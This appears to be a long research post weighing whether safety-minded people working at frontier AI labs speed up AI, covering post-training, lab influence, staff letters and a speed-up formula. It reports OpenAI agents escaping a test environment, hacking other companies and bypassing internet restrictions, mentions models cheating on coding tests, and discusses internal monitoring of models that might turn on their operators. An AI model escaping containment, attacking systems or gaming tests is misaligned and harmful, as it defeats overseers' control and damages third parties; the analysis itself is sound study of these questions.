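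Oliver Habryka disagreed. He thought human feedback was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own version in the years between them, not counting Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and added something like $10 billion to AI investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected the public to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

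The two were closer than this sounds, because Habryka was counting $10 billion out of total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year. Christiano was willing to accept the figure on that basis, and estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought money that went towards AGI counted for three to five times as much as other AI investment, and estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to human feedback, which would mean the method brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Both men's estimates are guesses, not based on measurement.

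They disagreed mainly about what OpenAI could have done without human feedback. Schulman's later account partly supports Christiano. He said a team could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but only by repeatedly training the model on its own answers after people had edited them, which he didn't think would have been easy. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it unsellable. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without human feedback. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without human feedback didn't.

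Habryka also remembered people defending the research, before ChatGPT, by saying it might not happen without them. Christiano said he had never believed that, and that the benefit came from doing it sooner so that harder safety research could start. But if his work did make the method available sooner, any effect it had on the labs' products would have come sooner too.

By October 2023 Christiano was somewhat less comfortable about ChatGPT. He told Patel that its publicity had probably done harm by speeding up AI, although he was glad that governments had started to prepare. He still thought alignment research reduced the risk of an AI takeover by enough to justify speeding up AI. He also argued that if the only reason to want slower AI is to have more time for alignment research, then alignment research can't do net harm by speeding up AI. This may be true of the field as a whole, but a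 single project can still do harm if it greatly increases software sales while teaching researchers little about alignment.

### Whether post-training matters less than scale

In its August 2024 review, 80,000 Hours rated post-training as less likely to speed up AI development than building larger models, because it expected scale, better data and better algorithms to contribute more to the next generation of models. It also said post-training could speed up AI development indirectly, because good products attract investment.

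After pre-training, the first large training run, developers can use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people like (human feedback) or answers that they can check for correctness, as with mathematics and computer code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Labs have used the second method to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

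There was already evidence against the review's assumption when 80,000 Hours published the review. In May 2024, Patel mentioned that the latest version of GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original on the Elo scale, which ranks models by head-to-head comparisons. With that gap, the newer version should win about 64% of the time. Schulman said that most of the gain came from post-training. He expected OpenAI to spend more computing power on post-training, although the ratio was still "pretty lopsided" in favour of pre-training. But a model can win such comparisons with clearer writing, so the score doesn't prove that GPT-4 had become much better at hard problems.

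The reasoning models are stronger evidence. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress in its main models came from post-training. But SemiAnalysis is an outside research firm, and OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training for readers to check the claim.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has shown how much post-training can improve another developer's model. It built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, by giving it further pre-training on code and then using reinforcement learning. The resulting model ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The web agency Digital Applied reports that Cursor used more computing power to post-train an earlier model, Composer 1.5, than its base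 model's developers had used on pre-training.

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers of another family of models report that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train AI), or 17% of all the computing they counted. They expect that share to grow. Their count leaves out the computing they had used to generate training data in advance. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and others, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. Scale AI sells this service, so it has a reason to promote the trend.

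This doesn't make post-training more important than pre-training in general. Sasha Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor got better results from reinforcement learning when it improved pre-training first. SemiAnalysis thinks OpenAI has fixed its pre-training problems and can now make progress on both pre-training and post-training.

Some of the recent gains may also be hard to repeat. If a lab uses 100 units of computing power on pre-training and one on reinforcement learning, it can do ten times as much reinforcement learning with only 9% more computing in total. Doing a hundred times as much would roughly double the total, and another tenfold increase after that would multiply it by more than five. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that reinforcement learning is nearing its limits and that labs will be left with giving models more time to think, which costs money with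 every use. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI accepts that the hardest tasks will be expensive to run but replies that the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks now clearly advances frontier models, and it uses many of the same methods as training on human feedback. This weakens the separation between safety and capabilities work. For example, a safety researcher might stop a model from cheating on its coding tests, which would make the model more trustworthy but would also make the tests a better way to teach it programming.

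### Research jobs and production jobs

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about the people they needed. It found that frontier labs divide technical safety work between researchers, who test new ideas, and production engineers, who build the successful ones into the models the labs sell. The engineers have to reduce harmful answers, for example, without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right.

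Production safety jobs are more likely than safety research jobs to make AI more profitable. An engineer who stops a model from refusing harmless requests has probably improved both its safety system and its sales. A researcher's work may never reach a product, but she is more likely to publish something that helps other labs.

Former fellows are more likely to get research jobs than production jobs. MATS reported that production work requires senior software engineering skills, which people usually develop over years in industry, and that labs mostly fill production jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. MATS described its findings as impressions from interviews, so they don't show how many jobs of each kind exist.

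This hiring pattern partly supports the argument for taking a capabilities job to build skills, because engineers already inside a lab have a better chance of getting a production safety job than outsiders do. But the jobs they are best placed to get are also the ones where safety work is hardest to separate from improving the product.

### The jobs least likely to speed up AI

Protecting a model's weights from theft doesn't make the model more capable, and it may slow the field down by making it harder for rivals to copy the lab's progress. Good security might win a lab some customers, such as banks and governments, but probably far fewer than a more capable model would. Labs also have less reason to move security staff to model training, because the jobs require different skills.

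People who test models for dangerous abilities can give a company reason to delay a release. Their work is more likely than security work to speed up AI development, partly because they have to find ways of getting the most out of a model. Automatically marked tests are also close to what labs need for reinforcement learning, so a company could turn a test of hacking or long programming tasks into training material. If the testers find nothing dangerous, the company can release the model with more confidence. Testers at independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have no product team to join, though their published methods can still help the labs.

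Governance staff who write a company's rules for releasing models don't improve the models or discover techniques that rivals could use, but they may end up arguing for weaker rules. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff at AI companies often do useful work, but warns of a conflict of interest because they help shape the laws that will bind their employer and its competitors. Ellen expects company lobbyists to try to open up markets and avoid real restrictions. A policy employee who persuaded a government not to require safety tests could speed up AI more than most engineers at her company.

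## Influence from inside, and what weakens it

Security staff, testers and governance staff may do little to speed up a lab, but most of the good they do depends on how the company responds to their work. An employee who wants to change a lab can do safety work that nobody else there would do, argue for better policies, refuse to cooperate, resign, or speak out in public. 80,000 Hours no longer thinks influence should be a big reason to join. Joe Rogero thinks worried people have already tried to steer the labs from inside and failed because of the financial incentives. Others still think a few people in the right place can do a lot.

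### Ten worried people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research argues for having people who worry about AI risk inside AI companies. He imagines a company that is rushing to build powerful AI and pays lip service to the risks, but has ten employees who seriously worry that its models might turn against the people running them. He thinks such a company could easily end up leading the field or level with more careful competitors, so he wants safety researchers to plan for that situation.

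The ten have little standing with management. The company must find it easier to tolerate their work than to stop it, so their safety measures have to use little computing power and can't make other people's jobs harder. They could build an elaborate system for monitoring the company's models if they ran it themselves. They could also gather evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues. Worried researchers elsewhere, who would far outnumber them, could design methods for them to use within these limits. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company.

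Shlegeris imagined the ten people having 3% of the company's computing power, and other researchers disputed the figure. Ten people make up 1% of the researchers at a company with 1,000. Someone who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate thought they would get more than a proportional share, because some of their projects would obviously make sense to the company. A critic guessed 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than its other research. On Denain and Wu's estimate of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, 3% would have been $150 million and 0.3% would have been $15 million. The critic thought even 0.3% was enough for useful safety work.

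The critic's main objection was that almost every useful measure disrupts other people's work. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting someone. The one likely exception, the critic said, was checking afterwards how staff had used the company's own models. Another commenter feared that the company would start to see people worried about AI risk as a nuisance and stop hiring them.

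OpenAI's superalignment team was in a much stronger position than the ten people Shlegeris describes. OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years, but 80,000 Hours says the company reportedly didn't deliver. So even a public promise and senior leaders don't guarantee that a safety team will get its resources. OpenAI still employs people to work on alignment, so the episode doesn't show that its safety staff achieve nothing.

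Shlegeris's argument favors working at the companies that worry people most. He excludes Anthropic because many people there would already try to put sensible safety measures in place, so one more would add much less. 80,000 Hours advises nearly the opposite, saying that people worried about catastrophic risks do much better at a company that acknowledges those risks and has teams working on them. A researcher at such a company has a better chance of getting a safety method adopted, but it is also more likely that a colleague would have developed the method without her.

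Rogero's objection would apply even if the ten succeeded. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with valuable safety research, but thinks most safety work at the labs either helps them keep building larger models or gives them an excuse to. Whether that is true of Shlegeris's careless company depends on what it would do without the ten. If it would build and release the same models anyway, their safeguards make the world safer. If their presence reassures a regulator or a large customer who would otherwise have objected, the company may release a dangerous model sooner because of them.

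### Arguing for better policies

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) makes a broader case for working at a frontier lab, arguing that it can study dangerous behaviour in its own models and publish the results, set an example for competitors and push for the right regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefits outweigh the harm it does by adding to the AI race. But he is wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic giving up a lot of money.

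He doesn't think the job would be wrong even if Anthropic did more harm than good overall. By default an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, but a particular job can work against it. He believes safety researchers he knows are doing good at institutions he trusts less than Anthropic. He also prefers the present world to one without Anthropic, though he adds that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead, which for some would be safety work elsewhere.

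Some people think the most urgent task is to get governments to restrain the labs, and that anyone who wants this should work outside the labs because the companies will resist. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important but doesn't think working outside is always better, since a lab can support regulation and share credible evidence of danger.

Carlsmith also accepts much of what the critics say. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He believes no company has an adequate plan for preventing this, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try to build AI far more capable than people. One reader thought the post read like a full justification for refusing the job. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same objections differently.

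Rogero doubts that anyone joining a lab now can slow it down. A new hire would have to reach an influential position in a company that wants to go faster, without coming to share its outlook. They would then have to argue against its financial interests and withstand the backlash for long enough to make a difference. Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours survey partly agreed, and would recommend taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior. Expert 4 also pointed out that the sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time anyone has to reach a senior position.

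According to 80,000 Hours, criticism is taken far more seriously when it comes from a high performer, so employees who want changes should spend almost all their working time doing their jobs well. Someone in a capabilities job who follows this advice earns influence by speeding up AI.

Safety frameworks are the best-known example of a policy that spread between labs. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's responsible scaling policy influenced OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and the timing makes this plausible. But governments were also asking the labs for such plans, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written them anyway. It's even harder to know what difference any one employee made. An employee worried about AI risk may have written a stricter document than someone else would have, but outsiders see only the final version.

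A company can also weaken its policy later. Carlsmith mentioned complaints that Anthropic had trained models in a more dangerous category before defining the warning tests it had promised, and that it had relaxed its rules against theft of model weights so that they no longer covered staff with access to the weights. He hadn't looked into the details and thought the decisions might have been reasonable, but he said the possibility of such revisions shows the limits of relying on voluntary policies.

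In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made this change even though it had by then attracted so many safety researchers that Carlsmith considered their concentration there a real concern. Some of them may have supported the change, since a company that pauses alone might hand the lead to a less careful one. It's hard to tell from outside whether the staff agreed or objected and were overruled.

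### Refusing and resigning

Employees have the most power when many of them threaten to leave together. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to quit. 80,000 Hours reports that Altman seemed willing to take them to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission wouldn't have bound them. Altman returned as CEO within days, and most of the board left.

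This is the clearest case here of employees changing what a lab did. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, but the board could hardly have run the company without its staff. The employees used their power to reinstate a chief executive whom the board had accused of dishonesty, and to defeat a board whose duty was to the mission rather than to shareholders. Many of them also owned shares that could have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed.

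The resignations of spring 2024 didn't save OpenAI's superalignment team, but they drew attention to the company's agreements against criticising it. OpenAI dropped those terms after a public outcry, so the departures probably helped change how it treats people who leave, though it's much less clear that they changed how it develops AI.

People who leave don't always mean it as a protest. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris said that most of those he had talked to left because they found the company very unpleasant to work at and thought they could do better research elsewhere. He said most hadn't directly criticised it afterwards. Another participant counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. One former employee said that distrust of OpenAI's leadership was a significant reason for leaving, but that its safety policies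 were not.

Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. If someone resigns, the company may hire a less worried replacement or none at all. But someone who leaves can have more influence outside. Daniel Kokotajlo probably reached far more people with *AI 2027* than he could have as a policy researcher at OpenAI. The group who left OpenAI in 2021 had an even larger effect by founding Anthropic.

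### Speaking in public

In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The following year California passed an AI safety law that protects lab whistleblowers. The letter may have helped, but the law's supporters had other reasons to want these protections.

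Rogero sympathises with the idea of keeping someone inside who could raise the alarm, but doubts that newcomers are well placed to do it. He expects labs to reserve their most sensitive information for senior researchers, and says some people already at the labs plan to speak out if they see an imminent danger. A company might keep a known whistleblower on the payroll but move her away from sensitive research. She would therefore have only one chance to speak out, and might wait too long for evidence that would convince outsiders.

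Lab staff made a much larger public statement on 28 July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). People kept signing, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported a total of 1,324.

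akrolsmir (2026) copied the letter's list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134. Nearly half (533) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter (267) signed anonymously, including people at Anthropic and OpenAI, although both companies had endorsed the letter.

The letter doesn't show that employees persuaded their employers, because many executives already agreed. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Metz and Ghaffary (2026), in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, point out that Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause. Worried staff may well have shaped that position in private, but the letter came too late to have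 caused it.

Meta is a better test, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, didn't share the letter's outlook. Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, but on the same day Zuckerberg said the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta declined to comment on the letter when CNN asked (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

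Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the executives who signed "could just stop". They answered that a company that stops alone will lose to the others. Anthropic had taken that view in February, when it gave up its pledge to pause. A joint slowdown would avoid this problem, but each lab could keep going until the others agreed.

The letter may still have made agreement easier. John Schulman, who now works at the lab Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. An employee who privately wants to slow down can now see that more than a thousand others, including her company's leaders, have said something similar. On 4 September, state lawmakers wrote a letter calling on the labs to work together on slowing down (New York State Assembly, 2026). They also wrote of pacing "the frontier", so the staff letter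 may have influenced them, but the reason they gave was that models had been going rogue.

OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer. In July it disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. Axios reported on 30 July that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

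In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) linked it to an agent bypassing restrictions on its internet access on 20 September.

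On either account, security incidents led to the pauses. Employees presumably had to investigate the incidents and judge how serious they were, so safety staff plausibly made a pause more likely or longer. But any company might stop to investigate after its software had attacked another firm, even if nobody there worried about human extinction.

### Changing views and changing staff

Influence inside a lab is of little use if working there changes how the employee wants to use it. Expert 1 told 80,000 Hours that people at labs that work on capabilities tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy. Expert 1 guessed that this was largely because of wishful thinking and pressure to conform, and recommended that alignment researchers spend part of their time at labs and part elsewhere.

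Expert 4 described how value drift might happen. Someone joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn machine learning, makes friends with the researchers and comes to appreciate what the systems can do. She ends up believing the risk is overblown, though she never heard an argument for this that would have convinced her when she arrived.

But a change of mind isn't always value drift, because colleagues may have good arguments and an insider has evidence that outsiders lack. Carlsmith published many of his views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so readers can compare them with what he writes later. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, but he won't promise that his views will never move closer to his colleagues'.

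The signatories of the July letter are some evidence that people can stay worried about AI risk after years at a lab. Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed in 2018 about getting into machine learning jobs, are both on akrolsmir's list as Anthropic employees. So are Carlsmith and Ethan Perez, the first success story on 80,000 Hours' advice page. But they risked little by signing, since Anthropic supported the letter. The list also leaves out everyone who read the letter and decided not to sign, so it can't replace a survey.

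A lab's staff can become less worried overall as people join and leave, even if nobody changes their mind. 80,000 Hours warns that companies select people who believe in their decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of a lab's 100 researchers think it is moving too fast. Ten of them resign, and only one of their ten replacements agrees with them, so the number falls from 30 to 21. An outsider would be unable to tell this from value drift.

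### Shares and exit terms

Employees also have money at stake. Much of the pay at frontier labs comes as shares that vest, meaning employees receive them gradually over several years as long as they stay. For example, an engineer might be granted shares worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns after 18 months, she keeps $750,000 and gives up $1.25 million. If the company has doubled in value by then, she gives up $2.5 million. 80,000 Hours says some people stay longer than they think they should because of such "golden handcuffs".

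Shares can also affect the judgement of people who stay. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a commenter asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity, and thought that anyone evaluating the rules for Claude's behaviour should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that further training or release was unsafe. Carlsmith had written that he would try to live so that he would be financially comfortable if he quit or the shares lost value, but he recognised that some risk remained. He also noted that AI investments can bias people outside the labs, although an influential employee has more power over the value of her own shares.

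Some people do give up the money. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV (2026) reported that he left before his equity vested.

OpenAI's old exit terms went further, because former employees who criticised the company risked losing their equity. In the engineer's case, that would have threatened the $750,000 she had already earned. The agreements also forbade people from mentioning that they existed, so prospective recruits couldn't tell whether former employees had kept quiet because they were satisfied or because they had signed an agreement. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, but has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

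Employees who haven't signed such an agreement can still find it hard to speak freely. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects some informal pressure, and says he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do roughly as much public writing as he wanted. He was already well known for his writing on AI risk, and a new graduate would probably have less bargaining power.

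## How much the added staff speed up a lab

Whatever influence worried employees gain inside a frontier lab, the lab also gets their work. Outsiders haven't measured how much faster that work makes a lab, and the labs don't seem to have published an answer. A short formula at least makes clear which facts matter:

speed-up ≈ a × (n / L) × (q − r × p)

- n is the number of people the advice and the fellowships added to the lab.
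- L is the number of research staff at the lab.
- a is how strongly progress responds to research labour. If a is 0.5, then 1% more labour makes progress 0.5% faster.
- q is the output of an added person, on a scale where the lab's average researcher produces 1.
- r is the chance that the lab would have filled the post anyway.
- p is what the replacement would have produced, on the same scale as q.

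An added employee does q units of work. Without her, the lab would have had a replacement, who does p units, with probability r. So she adds q − r × p units on average. Multiplying by n, the number of people the advice brought in, gives their total extra labour, and dividing by L turns that into a share of the lab's staff. Multiplying by a converts the share into a gain in speed. A lab that works 1% faster ends the year about 3.7 days ahead of where it would otherwise be.

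### Two illustrations

The inputs in these two cases are illustrative. In the first, 30 people join a lab with 3,000 research staff. They are average researchers (q = 1), the lab would have filled 90% of their posts without them, and the replacements would have been 90% as good. Each person therefore adds 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 of a researcher, and the lab gains the equivalent of 5.7 researchers. With a = 0.5, it moves about 0.1% faster, which is a third of a day per year. If the lab would otherwise have left all 30 posts empty, it gains 30 researchers and moves 0.5% faster, which is about two days per year.

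In the second case, ten people join a lab in its early years, when it has 50 research staff. They are 50% more productive than average, and without them the lab would have filled half of their posts with average researchers. Each therefore adds, on average, the work of one average researcher, so the lab has 20% more labour and moves 10% faster, gaining about 36 days of progress per year. The formula is only approximate when the added labour is this large, but an exact calculation with the same inputs gives 35 days.

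| Illustration | n | L | a | q | r | p | Speed-up | Days gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab today, posts easy to fill | 30 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Large lab today, posts otherwise empty | 30 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | – | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| Small early lab | 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% | 36 |

The early lab gains about 100 times as much as the large lab whose posts are easy to fill. Most of the gap comes from size, because 10 people out of 50 is a share 20 times larger than 30 out of 3,000. The rest comes from the assumption that each early recruit adds about five times as much as a recruit at the large lab.

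The large lab gains fewer days from the 30 people each year because it keeps growing. If its staff doubles annually and all 30 stay, their share of the staff halves each year. The total gain over many years then approaches twice the first year's, so it stays under four days even if the lab would have hired nobody else in their place.

### How large the labs are

Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which summarises the company's own study of its workforce, reports that 56% of staff are technical. That makes about 3,000 technical staff, the figure used in the first illustration. But some of them build products or internal tools. If only half of the technical staff do research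 that improves the models, L is 1,500 and the speed-up doubles.

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026). If OpenAI has the same share of technical staff as Anthropic, its technical staff would grow from about 2,500 to about 4,500.

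Total headcount is becoming a worse guide to the number of research staff, because the labs now hire so many people to sell their products. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of vacancies at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Google's headcount is even harder to compare, because Epoch AI's *AI companies* counts only staff in Google's main AI division, which leaves out many support staff of the kind included in OpenAI's total.

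The n of 30 is roughly the number of former fellows Clay found at frontier labs outside the safety teams. They were probably spread over several labs, so assigning all of them to one lab overstates that lab's gain. But the advice also reached people who never attended a fellowship, and nobody has counted them. The large lab would need 60 added people to move 1% faster if their posts would otherwise have stayed empty, or about 316 if the posts were as easy to fill as in the first row of the table.

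About a tenth of Anthropic's employees (533 people) signed July's letter on pacing AI development. If career advice had brought in all of them, and nobody would have replaced them, the formula would give a speed-up of about 5%, or 18 days per year. This is far too high an estimate of the advice's effect, because the signatories include safety researchers and people who would have worked there anyway.

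### How far progress depends on researchers

Economists can estimate how much added staff speed up research from what a lab spends on people and chips. If a lab could get more research by moving a dollar from chips to salaries, it would keep moving dollars until the last one spent on each produced the same amount of research. At that point, if people account for 30% of research spending, 1% more people would produce about 0.3% more research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this result to estimate how strongly research responds to labour and computing power.

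A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. The share now seems to be lower. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in its latest quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, and nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Personnel therefore accounts for about 15% of the two combined.

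This estimate is crude because the first figure includes sales staff and the second includes the cost of running Claude for customers. If half of the computing bill went to research and all the staff counted as researchers, the share would be about 25%. To reach the 50% in the illustrations, Anthropic would have to spend only a sixth of its computing bill on research.

The share of spending is misleading if a lab can't buy what it wants. A lab that can't get enough chips would gain less from another researcher than its budget suggests, while a lab that can't find enough good people would gain more. Nick Joseph said in 2024 that people and time were scarcer than computing power at Anthropic, which suggests it was short of people rather than chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that a lab's spending shows what it believes each input is worth, even if it spends badly.

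Researchers also produce only part of AI progress. They find better methods, but models also improve because labs train them with more computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Over a similar period, labs have increased the computing they use to train models four- to fivefold each year. Counted in doublings, better methods account for about 42% of the combined gain. A more recent estimate, that methods improve tenfold each year, would raise this share to about 60%.

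Multiplying a labour share of 15% to 33% by these fractions gives a value for a of roughly 0.06 to 0.2, if research output turns into better methods one for one. Cunningham and colleagues make the same assumption in their calibration, because both have been roughly tripling each year. The 0.5 in the illustrations therefore looks high. If a is 0.1, every speed-up in the table would be a fifth as large, and the two days would become about nine hours. The true value of a may be higher over several years, since better methods make better products, which bring in money for more computing.

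### Whether chips can replace researchers

The labs' spending can also suggest whether an added researcher matters more or less as chips get cheaper. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to find out how easily a lab could replace research labour with computing power. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity above 1 means a lab can largely make up for a shortage of either by buying more of the other, while an elasticity close to 0 means it needs both in fairly fixed proportions.

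Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this means they were replacing people with chips, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment near their scale needed more computing each year. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing by the number of such experiments a lab could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this second estimate, a lab that hires more researchers without running more large experiments gets almost nothing from the new hires.

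The data are too limited to choose between the two. They cover only 27 combinations of lab and year, and the staff figures don't separate researchers from everyone else. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every lab used a third as much computing on research as on training every year, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research and development computing that year, although the categories may be defined differently. A different ratio wouldn't distort the results if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did. Cunningham's team, which includes Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

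Both estimates, though, start from the fact that labs have been spending a falling share of their money on people. If spending shares are a fair guide, the value of a was higher in the early years than it is now, and 0.5 fits the small early lab better than the large one today.

### Whether someone else would have done the work

The largest uncertainty in the first illustration is r, the chance that the lab would have filled the posts anyway. Lowering r from 90% to zero makes the answer about five times larger.

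80,000 Hours thinks people put too much weight on replaceability. It has heard applicants argue that taking a harmful job does no real harm because many others want it. It replies that a job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person, even though hiring rounds are imperfect. In the formula, p is then lower than q. If the lab would certainly have filled a post with someone 90% as good, the person who takes it still adds a tenth of a researcher.

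Recent figures on pay support 80,000 Hours' view that the labs are short of talent. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that the company's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 people, mostly on salaries and share awards. At Anthropic, the average cost per employee in the latest quarter was over $322,000, and about two-thirds of its personnel bill was stock. A lab wouldn't pay this much if it could easily find equally good people for less. But several labs could also be bidding for the same few people, which would raise their pay without adding anyone to the field.

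Labs do not always have a fixed number of posts to fill. Epoch AI points out that a single advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. If a lab hires everyone above a certain standard, a person who accepts an offer does not displace another candidate, so r is close to 0.

80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in a decision. It also argues, on moral grounds that don't depend on the formula, that someone who believes a job is harmful has a strong common-sense reason not to do it, even if another person would.

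However, it has probably become easier for a lab to find a close substitute for a junior hire, such as a recent fellow. Between early 2025 and 2026, the share of juniors among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and about a third of its machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI, according to Financial Express. Fewer junior vacancies presumably mean more able applicants for each one. A senior researcher with rare experience is much harder to replace.

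In the 80,000 Hours survey, Expert 8 thought the incentives to do capabilities work far exceed anything 80,000 Hours readers could add. Expert 6 said some capabilities work has less effect because others are already doing something very similar. So r can be high even when the lab has no replacement for an employee, if a competitor would have made her discovery a few months later.

The value of r also depends on whether the question is about one lab or the whole field. Suppose each of the 30 recruits beats a runner-up, who then joins a rival lab that wouldn't otherwise have found anyone. The first lab gains very little, but the field gains 30 researchers. If the field had three labs with 3,000 research staff each, and a was 0.5, it would move about 0.17% faster, or 0.6 days per year. People who say that the labs can easily fill their posts are usually thinking of one lab. For the pace of AI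 as a whole, r is the chance that a runner-up who isn't hired stays out of frontier AI, and this is probably much lower than 0.9.

### Testing the early case against GPT-3

The small early lab in the second illustration resembles OpenAI in its first years. Epoch AI records 52 staff there in 2016, including some who did no research. OpenAI was larger by the time it published GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020, so for those years the illustration's 50 people better match one line of research there than the whole company.

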